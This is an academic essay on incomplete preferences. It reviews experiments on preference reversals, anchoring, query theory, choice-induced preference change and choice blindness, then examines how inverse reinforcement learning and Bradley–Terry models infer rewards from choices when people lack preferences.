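Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences and proposes a rule for choosing without them. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends this approach to a series of choices. Petersen's agent considers whole plans, sets aside the unacceptable ones and follows one of the rest. Petersen aims to show that this agent can avoid every foreseeable loss and will never pass up a sure gain.

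Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, and that it works if they must be complete but can be indeterminate, as the vagueness view suggests. So someone who defends completeness against the small-improvement test by giving up transitivity still faces the money-pump argument.

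The vagueness view also explains what is wrong with the two swaps. Moving from A with the raise to B is an improvement only if the weight on pay is below about 0.46. Moving from B to plain A is an improvement only if the weight is above 0.5. Each swap is an improvement on some admissible weights, but no single weight makes both swaps improvements.

### Whether following the rule settles a preference

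After taking B, an agent who follows Thornley's rule will refuse plain A whenever anyone offers it, so she behaves as if she preferred B to A. The more options she turns down, the more of her later choices the rule decides, and after enough refusals she might behave as if she had no gaps left in her preferences.

John Wentworth raises this worry in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understands Petersen's agent, it selects a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that following one acceptable plan doesn't make the others unacceptable. Suppose an agent faces plain A, A with the raise, and B, and takes B. If offered the same options again, it might take A with the raise, so an observer who concluded that it preferred B could easily mispredict its next choice. Wentworth answers that he is interested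 in the preferences the agent's behaviour reveals, and that these may differ from the ones it started with.

If a preference is only a pattern in choice, Wentworth is right about the choices that the rule now decides. On this view, an agent who always chooses B over plain A prefers B, so a behavioural deflationist can't say that she still lacks a preference between them.

If a preference is a ranking of the jobs themselves, the agent who follows the rule hasn't settled anything. Someone who had come to put a weight of exactly 0.45 on pay would prefer B to A unless A's pay score was above about 8.67, whatever her past offers. The agent refuses A at any pay score below 8.5, because she turned it down at 8.5. If she had turned it down at 9, she would refuse it at any score below 9. Her limit depends on her past offers and not on how much she cares about pay. If she forgot those offers, she would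 be free to take plain A again.

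## Experiments on whether asking and choosing create preferences

Someone who follows Thornley's rule lets the offers she has turned down determine her later choices. Psychologists and economists have found similar effects in people who follow no such rule. People's preferences can depend on how a researcher asks about them and on what they have just chosen. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to show or state a preference, such as having them make a choice, name a price or give a rating. If an agent already ranks one option above another, different elicitation procedures should reveal the same ranking, apart from the occasional careless answer.

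### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. Every pair contained a P bet, which gave a high probability of a modest win, and a $ bet, which gave a smaller chance of a large win. In one pair, the P bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $ bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average.

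The researchers ran three versions. In the first, 173 students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the second, 66 students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. In the third, 14 students played the bets for money. Each student went through all the choices and prices three times, and the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round.

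| Experiment | P-bet choices followed by a higher price for the $ bet | $-bet choices followed by a higher price for the P bet |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers don't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that if the students had a single ranking and sometimes misreported it, the two kinds of reversal would have been about equally common. The students in the first experiment also didn't seem indifferent. They rated the strength of their preference for the bet they chose at almost 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high for choices they later reversed.

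Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. Their second experiment supports the idea that people use the information differently in the two tasks. When the $ bet's prize was larger relative to the P bet's, people put a higher price on the $ bet, but their choices did not change. Differences in the possible losses affected choices but not prices. Later eye-tracking research also suggests that people divide their attention between amounts and probabilities differently when pricing than when choosing. The adjustment part of the explanation is less secure, since *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, a recent paper on anchoring, reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from a starting number.

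Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. One interview they transcribed was with a student who chose the P bet all three times and always priced it at 400 points, though he priced the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. Six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when they saw how a trader could exploit their answers to take their points repeatedly, and two refused to change anything. The students who changed their answers may have been correcting a mistake, but they may also have been giving in to an experimenter whose comments became steadily more pointed.

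In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible explanations for the effect, from weak incentives to students' suspicion of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. The reversals still occurred. Students who played for real money reversed 70% of their P-bet choices, compared with 56% for students who did not. These percentages leave out everyone who chose the $ bet, and incentives may also affect how many people do that, so the difference doesn't establish that incentives make people less consistent. But the results make it hard to maintain that people reverse only because they have no reason to take care.

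Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had more practice with bets than students. Collins and James (2015) credit Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, with reducing the incidence of reversals by using markets in which people could repeat their decisions and get feedback.

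The agent with two job offers could reverse her preference in the same way. When she chooses between the jobs, she might put a weight of 0.45 on pay and take B. When she puts a cash value on each offer, she is thinking about money, so she might use a weight of 0.55 and value A more highly. Both weights are admissible, so neither answer conflicts with her values. If she instead had one true weight, at least one answer would be a mistake. An observer who saw only the reversal couldn't tell whether she had one true weight or a range of admissible ones.

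A researcher could get closer to an answer by changing the options. If people reverse their preferences because their values allow a range of weights, they should stop reversing once one option is better at every weight in that range. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the two bets in each pair almost the same average value, so they were testing the cases where preferences are most likely to be missing.

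### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Reversals depend on options that are hard to compare. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked how well people know what a single thing is worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

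A student who doesn't know what keyboards cost might treat any number as a hint, so the researchers used something with no market price. They played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths, over nine trials. People first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. The difference did not shrink over the nine trials, although by then participants knew exactly what they were pricing.

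Ariely and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 students, sounds ten times as long and payments ten times as large, again using social security numbers. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. Students also asked for more to hear a 300-second sound if they had just priced a shorter one ($5.56) than if they had just priced a longer one ($3.65).

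In every version, people's answers were consistent with one another. They asked for more money to hear longer sounds. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their social security number. When the 90 students ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, their social security numbers made no difference to the ranking. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because people's valuations are consistent but start from an arbitrary point.

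Their explanation uses a range much like the range of admissible weights. Suppose the most a shopper would pay could be anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so her values don't determine whether she should buy either bottle. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine, she treats that answer as a precedent and will also pay $25 for the rare one. Her later choices could then be consistent even though her first one was arbitrary.

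An experiment with 44 students tested the idea of a precedent. Each student heard three different sounds. Before pricing each one, they answered a question about an amount of money, which rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for others. By the third sound, everyone had considered the same three amounts, but those who had begun with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had begun with 10 cents asked for 45. If the students had treated the amounts as information about the sounds, the order should not have mattered.

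People may be unsure whether they would pay for an experience or need to be paid to put up with it. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Later researchers have found weaker effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of how an initial number, or anchor, affects the prices people state. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). In studies that used openly random anchors, it was 0.21, which means the anchor accounted for about 4% of the variation in prices. In the original experiment with six products, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

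Effects also tended to be smaller in more recent studies, and the results varied much more than chance would explain. Paying participants according to their answers made no clear difference. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring on questions of fact, by contrast, replicates reliably.

In one of the largest single tests, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, found no effect. They preregistered their plan and had 316 participants in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90. Each participant said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each extra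 euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by an estimated 2 cents (95% confidence interval: −10 to +14 cents).

Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that wine may be too familiar for anchoring to work well, and that people who roll the dice themselves can see that the number is arbitrary. But Ariely and colleagues also used wine and openly arbitrary numbers, so neither suggestion fully explains the difference in results. Arbitrary numbers probably do sometimes affect what people will pay, but the threefold differences in the first experiment are probably not typical.

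People in these experiments were consistent when they compared a keyboard with a trackball, or a long noise with a short one, but inconsistent when they had to put a monetary value on a noise. Preference gaps should be most common in comparisons like the last one, because there is no obvious rate for exchanging noise for money.

### The order in which people question themselves

Anchoring experiments show that a starting point can matter without showing what happens in the person's mind. Query theory is one proposal about the mechanism. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) set it out in *Aspects of Endowment*, and it has four parts:

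1. People work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "what is good about keeping this?" and "what could I do with the money?"
2. They answer these questions one at a time.
3. Recalling the answers to one question makes it harder to recall answers to the next, so the earlier question has more influence.
4. The situation affects which question they ask first.

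The researchers tested this on the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask for more money to give up an object they own than others would accept instead of receiving it. Participants typed out their thoughts while deciding what a mug was worth to them. Owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, while non-owners tended to think first of reasons to take the money. When the researchers told people to consider these reasons in the opposite order, the endowment effect disappeared. *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result for people's reluctance to wait for a reward.

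These are stronger tests than a questionnaire about people's reasons would be, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions and the valuations changed as predicted. But people may still have preferences to discover even if query theory is right. Suppose the agent with two offers spends so long listing the attractions of B that she forgets her sister lives near A. If being near her sister matters to her and would settle the comparison, the order of her questions has led her to the wrong answer. If she recalls everything but hasn't settled how much pay matters to her, the order may, through the same mechanism, determine which of two acceptable answers she gives.

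### The case for preferences that experience reveals

Charles Plott, who had failed to remove the reversals in 1979, later argued that economists can learn little about experienced people from such results. In a 1996 paper, he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people have stable preferences but don't have immediate access to them. In his account, they respond impulsively and make mistakes when a task is new. As they practise, get feedback and face real consequences, their choices become more consistent and come to reflect the preferences they had all along.

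On this view, we should expect the drop in reversals that Grether and Cox achieved. The hypothesis is also somewhat plausible from everyday experience. Someone who has never sold anything may ask too much for a mug because she thinks she is supposed to haggle, and learn after a few rounds that this loses her sales.

Braga and Starmer (2005) assess the hypothesis in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. They distinguish learning how an institution works, such as the rules of an auction, from learning what one values. The seller who stops haggling has learned how the institution works. If anomalies fade only because people come to understand an experiment's rules, those people may have had a definite preference from the start, or they may still lack one. Braga and Starmer find that repeated markets remove some anomalies, but they do not think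 this vindicates the hypothesis, because the anomalies may fade for other reasons.

One such reason is that people who are unsure what something is worth to them move their bids towards the prices they have seen. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, call this the shaping hypothesis. Discovery and shaping can both make bids settle down. If people discover their own preferences, two groups of similar people should settle on roughly the same bids wherever they started, but if prices shape their preferences, each group should settle near whatever price it happened to see.

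Ariely and colleagues ran a version of their noise experiment that separates the two. They put 53 students into small markets, in which the three lowest bidders heard the sound and got paid. Half the markets started with a question about 10 cents and the others with a question about a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each market drew closer together, but the gap between the two kinds of market remained. For the longest sound, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent markets and $2.11 in the dollar markets. This favours shaping, at least for unfamiliar noises over nine rounds.

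The wine experiment in Amsterdam gives shaping some further support, even though the dice had no effect. Participants priced the wine, traded it in groups of two or eight, and then priced it again. Their valuations became more alike within each group, and other traders influenced them more in the larger groups. If each person had only been finding out how much she liked the wine, there would have been no particular reason for her valuation to end up near those of the people she had traded with. But some participants may have been learning what the bottle would cost in a shop, which could change their valuations without changing how much they wanted the wine.

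In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Itamar Simonson defends stable preferences without relying on markets. He argues that researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. Their experiments use closely matched options and vary the context, which helps detect construction but is a poor way to measure how common it is. A shopper may pick a medium pillow because it sits between a soft one and a firm one, but the display doesn't determine how well she sleeps on it. Simonson thinks people have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never come across. These can lie dormant until the right product appears.

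In their reply to Simonson's paper, Bettman, Luce and Payne agree that many preferences are stable. They argue that this is compatible with construction, because people can use stable tastes when they construct a preference. Dhar and Novemsky, also replying to Simonson, suggest that the field emphasized construction because it was interested in showing that people violate rational choice theory, and that researchers should pay more attention to what people's preferences are about.

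Simonson is right that a disposition can exist before anyone consults it, and a preference that follows from such a disposition is discovered. But the claim is hard to test, because if a researcher infers a dormant preference only after someone likes a product, almost any liking could count as discovery. The inference is more convincing when the researcher can predict the liking beforehand, for instance from how the same person responded to similar products. A disposition to enjoy both a high salary and interesting work may also leave the choice between two jobs open, just as the agent's weights do.

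Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position that they attribute to most researchers, in which people construct preferences when a domain is new to them and can then develop stable ones through experience. An experienced shopper who recalls a settled preference may be recalling one she constructed years ago.

### Whether choosing makes people like what they chose

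Preferences may also change after a choice. Jack Brehm (1956) asked 225 women to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a coffee maker, and then let each choose one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they tended to rate the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. The change was larger when they had first rated the two products similarly. Psychologists call this widening difference the spread, and many took it as evidence that people adjust their preferences to feel better about a choice.

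In *How Choice Affects and Is Affected by Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the design can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates posters out of ten. Her true liking for each poster is either 4 or 6, with equal chance, and never changes. Each rating she gives is one point too high or one point too low, also with equal chance. The researcher picks two posters that she rated 5 and lets her choose one. Each is either a 6 that she underrated or a 4 that she overrated. If she likes one more, she chooses it, and her next ratings will average 6 for that poster and 4 for the other, matching her true liking.

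| True liking of the two posters | Her choice | Average change in the chosen poster's rating | Average change in the rejected poster's rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Either | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | The 6 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 and 6 | The 6 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | Either | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average spread is 1 point. Her choice did not cause the spread. The choice and her second ratings gave the researcher the same new information about which poster she had liked more all along.

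Chen and Risen recommended comparing people who rate, choose and rate again with people who rate twice and only then choose. In the example, both groups would show a spread of 1 point, although the second group had not yet chosen when they gave their second ratings. Choosing can account only for the amount by which the first group's spread exceeds the second's. When Chen and Risen had people rate twice before choosing, those people did show a spread.

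Decades of earlier findings therefore deserve less weight, but the effect still appears in better-designed studies. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium.

Another way to avoid the problem is to stop people's likings from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told participants that two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one anyway. No destinations appeared. Participants learned afterwards which one they had supposedly chosen, and later rated it higher than before. Their ratings did not rise in this way when a computer chose for them. A prior liking can't explain the difference,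 because participants were shown no destinations when they chose.

It is less clear why choosing has this effect. Brehm worked within cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their attitudes and actions conflict, and change their attitudes to reduce it. The theory predicts that students who write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more if they feel free to refuse. In a study published in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on this prediction in 39 laboratories and did not find the difference. Their result weakens the dissonance explanation, but it doesn't undermine the effect that Enisman and colleagues measured, because it concerns essays and not choices between products.

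### Choices that people did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of these trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter when the researchers also counted people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Many participants gave reasons that could not have been behind their choice, such as liking the earrings on a woman they had rejected when the woman they had chosen wore none.

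These reasons show that people can sincerely explain a preference their choice did not express, but by themselves they don't show that the preference changed. Someone might invent a reason out of politeness, or find both faces attractive and mention whatever catches her eye.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) therefore had participants choose between the same pairs again after the swaps, and rate the faces, in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Participants were more likely to choose a face they had at first rejected if the researchers had presented it as their choice, and they rated it higher. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect on political attitudes in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, and some of the changes were still there a week later.

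The problem that Chen and Risen identified doesn't easily explain this result. In their example, people on average choose the face they like more, so imprecise ratings should make the rejected face do worse the second time. Here it did better. The result could still be biased, because people may miss a swap mainly when their first choice was close to a toss-up, or a slip. They would then often choose the other face later even without the swap. The fairest comparison is with similar pairs that the researchers didn't swap, but this works only if the choices were equally close.

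Suppose this happened to the agent with two job offers. She tells a friend that she prefers A, and a week later he says, "I remember you said B." If she believes him, she may start explaining what she likes about B and come to rank it first, although neither her values nor the merits of the jobs favoured B when she believed him. If she had a preference gap, his mistake led her to construct a preference, but if A was ahead at every weight she accepted, it led her to give up a preference she already had.

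### When the results bear on whether there was anything to discover

Whether these people constructed a preference therefore depends on whether they had a gap beforehand. None of the experiments on asking or choosing checks this directly, but the small-improvement test could. In *Hard Cases of Comparison* (2016), Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter studied whether ordinary people make the judgements this test needs. In a series of surveys, they asked people to compare options, including hard cases in which neither seemed better. The answers distinguished these cases from ties, since people often did not judge one option better than the other even after it was slightly improved.

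This makes it less likely that the judgement is a philosopher's invention. But the test requires the same person to make three judgements, and the percentage who made each one may not show how many people made all three. If 60% of people made each judgement, there could still be nobody who made all three. Even someone who made all three might have a vague preference, or one she isn't aware of.

The experiments on pricing and query theory are strong evidence that people often compute a comparison when asked, because a stored ranking would not depend on whether the question was about a price or a choice. But they don't show that people had no preference beforehand, since someone can compute an answer wrongly under pressure even when there is a right one. The corrected versions of the free-choice experiments have the same limit. If a woman slightly preferred the toaster, chose it and now prefers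 it strongly, choosing has strengthened a preference she already had.

The invented holiday choices and the swapped photographs come closer to showing that there was no preference to discover. In both cases, researchers gave people a false belief about what they had chosen, and their later preferences shifted to match it. The belief was unrelated to the merits of either option or to anything the person cared about. Where the person also valued the two options about equally, the simplest explanation is that the false belief, rather than her existing attitudes, determined her preference. The anchoring experiments would support the same conclusion for prices, especially since more experience of the noise didn't remove the difference, but the weaker replications make it unwise to rely on them much.

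All of this evidence concerns attitudes, so Regan could accept every result and still say that one holiday was better and that people who came to prefer the other were mistaken. No experiment that only varies what people believe or attend to can refute him. Experiments could more easily count against subjectivists, because researchers can at least partly measure people's attitudes. They could first find people who have a gap between two jobs, testing for it with a raise that each person clearly values, and then vary only whether those people think about pay or interesting work first. If the order decided which job people settled on, and they kept to it after considering the jobs in the other order, it would be hard to say that their attitudes had already contained the answer.

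## What choices reveal about values when some preferences are missing

Experimenters can question people before and after a choice, but a computer system that learns what people want can often observe only their choices. AI researchers usually design such systems on the assumption that people's choices reflect how much they value each outcome. That assumption fails when someone chooses without having a preference.

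### From choices to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method of inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each action in each situation, and an AI system learns to act in ways that earn a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes how someone acts and searches for a reward function that would explain their actions. A system that only imitated the person couldn't do better than they do, and it might not know what to do somewhere new. If the system has instead learned that a driver wants to arrive quickly and safely, it can plan a route through a city the driver has never visited.

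People don't always act on their goals, so the designers also need an assumption about mistakes. The most common one is noisy rationality, on which people sometimes choose a worse option but are more likely to choose one with a higher reward. The probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two options, this gives the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

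P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and exp(−d) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −d. If the rewards are equal, the person takes each option half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she takes A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, she takes A 95% of the time. Someone who knows the probability P that she takes A can calculate the difference in reward as ln(P / (1 − P)).

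Both methods assume complete preferences. A reward function gives each outcome a single number, so any two outcomes are either ranked or tied. If jobs A and B have equal rewards, any increase in A's reward makes the probability of choosing A greater than a half. Rewards therefore can't represent an agent who ranks neither job above the other, both before and after the modest raise.

Researchers often collect data in a way that assumes people can compare any two alternatives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers generally make people state a preference between two alternatives and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person can then appear to have limited rationality, because she has to give an answer that her values don't determine.

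### Three histories behind one choice

Wang describes three ways someone could come to choose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The person may have preferred Lisbon from the start, may have had no preference and picked Lisbon arbitrarily, or may have started with no preference and come to prefer Lisbon by deliberating. An AI system that learns only from the choice can't distinguish between these cases.

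To see how preference gaps affect an inferred reward, suppose three groups of 100 people choose between jobs A and B. In the first group, everyone already has a preference. In the second, everyone has a preference gap and picks whichever offer letter is on top of the pile, which is A's three times out of four. In the third, everyone starts with a gap and then commits, in Chang's sense, to a feature of one of the jobs.

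| Group | Before choosing | Number who take A | Fitted difference in reward | People who choose the same job on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing preferences | 75 prefer A, 25 prefer B | 75 | 1.10 | 100% |
| Pickers | All 100 have a gap | 75 | 1.10 | 62.5% |
| Committers | All 100 have a gap, then 75 commit to A and 25 to B | 75 | 1.10 | 100% |

The fitted difference is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or ln 3, in every group, although the pickers could by chance choose A slightly more or less than 75 times. On a retest, a picker repeats the first choice with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. An observer has to follow individuals to notice this, because about 75 of the pickers will again choose A.

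If an analyst assumes everyone in a group shares the same rewards, the Bradley–Terry model also predicts that 62.5% of people will repeat their choice. This prediction matches the retest only for the pickers, none of whom prefers A.

A retest can still mislead. People who slightly prefer A but often choose carelessly could give the same answers as the pickers. A picker may also repeat her choice because she remembers it, or because choosing a job has made her like it more. She would then look like someone who had a preference all along.

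No retest can separate the committers from the people with standing preferences, because by then both groups have preferences and act on them. An observer would need data from before the committers made up their minds. For example, a researcher could have asked everyone to choose between similar jobs several times in the previous month. People with standing preferences would have answered consistently, while the future committers would probably have wavered. But being asked repeatedly might have led some of them to commit earlier.

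The difference matters to someone advising the next applicant, though not to someone who only wants to predict what these people will do next. If she resembles the people with standing preferences, she probably already prefers one of the jobs, and an adviser can help her work out which. If she resembles the committers, she has no preference between them, and an adviser who tells her that she prefers A is wrong, even though 75% of people like her end up choosing it.

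### What a small raise adds

The small-improvement test requires two more comparisons. Suppose the pickers also choose between job A with the modest raise and job A without it, and 99% take the raise. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Odds of 99 to 1 for the raise and 3 to 1 for plain A over B give 297 to 1 for A with the raise over B, so the model predicts that 99.7% will choose A with the raise. But if the pickers ignore the raise when the other option is B and keep taking the letter on top, only 75% will.

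No set of rewards fits all three results. If an analyst has equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are a compromise:

| Comparison | Pickers who choose the option named first | Percentage under the best-fitting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A or B | 75% | 61% |
| A with the raise or plain A | 99% | 85% |
| A with the raise or B | 75% | 89% |

An analyst who checks the model's fit will therefore notice a problem that a single comparison could not reveal. But the problem may not be a preference gap. The people with standing preferences could produce the same percentages if the 25 who prefer B prefer it so strongly that the raise doesn't change their minds. To rule this out, the analyst would have to give the same individuals the same choices several times.

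Even then, some people may have complete preferences but make more mistakes when the options are very different. People can easily tell that the same job with more pay is better, but comparing a well-paid job with an interesting one is much harder. Someone who slightly prefers A to B could therefore almost always choose A with a raise over A without one, yet choose B over A a quarter of the time, with or without the raise. Wang concludes that choices alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

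The test can also miss a gap. Suppose an agent who has to choose picks a weight at random from her range of 0.4 to 0.6 and takes the job that scores higher at that weight. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models forced choices in a similar way. Her chance of taking A is then the share of the range that favours it, which is 50% without a raise, 69% with the modest raise and 86% at a pay score of 9. The fitted differences in reward would be 0, 0.81 and 1.79, the same as for an agent who started out indifferent and responded noisily to each improvement.

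She always chooses A with the raise over plain A, which would look odd on that interpretation. But an analyst who treats this as evidence of a missing preference must assume that people make mistakes equally often in easy and hard comparisons.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could learn a person's goals and mistakes together. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", the process, flaws included, that turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing.

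Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is simple, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function was. If an agent takes job A, for instance, an observer could explain it in any of these ways:

- She prefers A and chooses rationally.
- She prefers B and reliably chooses what she likes least.
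- She doesn't care about either job and takes A out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reveal their goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that already contains the person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add a flat reward function and a planner that ignores it. It is also easy to reverse both a reward function and its planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

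A reasonable account, by contrast, has to specify which biases a person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann use the anchoring experiments to show how much detail this requires. If an arbitrary number changes what a student would pay for a keyboard, the observer has to decide how much of the price is bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal support for the claim that every reasonable account is more complex than the absurd ones, and their argument assumes a sensible choice of programming language.

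They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions. Sometimes the assumption is easy to make. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game. The researchers could then infer from the players' serves what the players believed about their chances.

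An observer can safely assume that people don't reliably pursue the opposite of what they want, but this doesn't help to decide whether an agent's weight on pay is 0.45, 0.55 or not a single number at all. Habit is also a more plausible explanation when preferences are missing. It is nearly right about the pickers, whose values favour neither job, though it would be absurd as an account of somebody's whole life. It is not exactly right because it assumes a flat reward function, which ranks the jobs as equal, whereas the pickers' values don't rank them at all. An observer who never allows habit as an explanation will attribute to the pickers a preference they don't have.

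Other results show that choices leave some of the reward undetermined even if the observer is right about how people make mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem from economics and machine learning about noisily rational agents whose choices lead from one state to another. Their behaviour fits a reward function r exactly as well as it fits

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

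where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, β is how much the agent discounts the future, E is the expected value, and Φ can give any number to each state. The change amounts to a bonus for entering a state and an equal charge for leaving it, so it doesn't affect which course of action is best.

For example, suppose a career consists of a year of training and a year of work, and nobody can do one without the other. An observer might explain a person's choices by giving the training a reward of −2 and the work a reward of 8, or by giving them 5 and 1. Both versions total 6, so they predict the same decisions about whether to start the career. (The second comes from the first if Φ is 7 for someone who has finished training and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.) Now suppose an AI system finds a way for her to skip the training. Skipping it raises the total to 8 under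 the first version but lowers it to 1 under the second. A system that uses the wrong version could therefore give her bad advice about skipping the training, even if it predicts everything she has done so far.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same general point, but adds that some predictions about new situations hold under every reward function that fits the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to a wider range of states and actions, and notes that behaviour also does not determine the rewards for actions the agent never takes.

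The size of a reward is uncertain too. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, multiplying all the rewards by ten can leave behaviour the same if the noise grows to match. The 1.10 in the job example therefore measures the difference in reward relative to how noisy people's choices are, not how much anyone cares. The review also warns that a fitted reward can reflect things the observer left out, such as people's beliefs and constraints. If many people turn down job B because they can't get a visa, the fitted reward may make it look as if they dislike the work.

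*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much of the reward stays undetermined under each of the most common models of behaviour, and how far people can depart from the model before the inferences go wrong. These results all assume that the person has a reward function to recover. When someone has a preference gap, no single reward function represents her preferences, but the analyst will still get one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own, as with the pickers' 1.10.

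### Purifying choices of error

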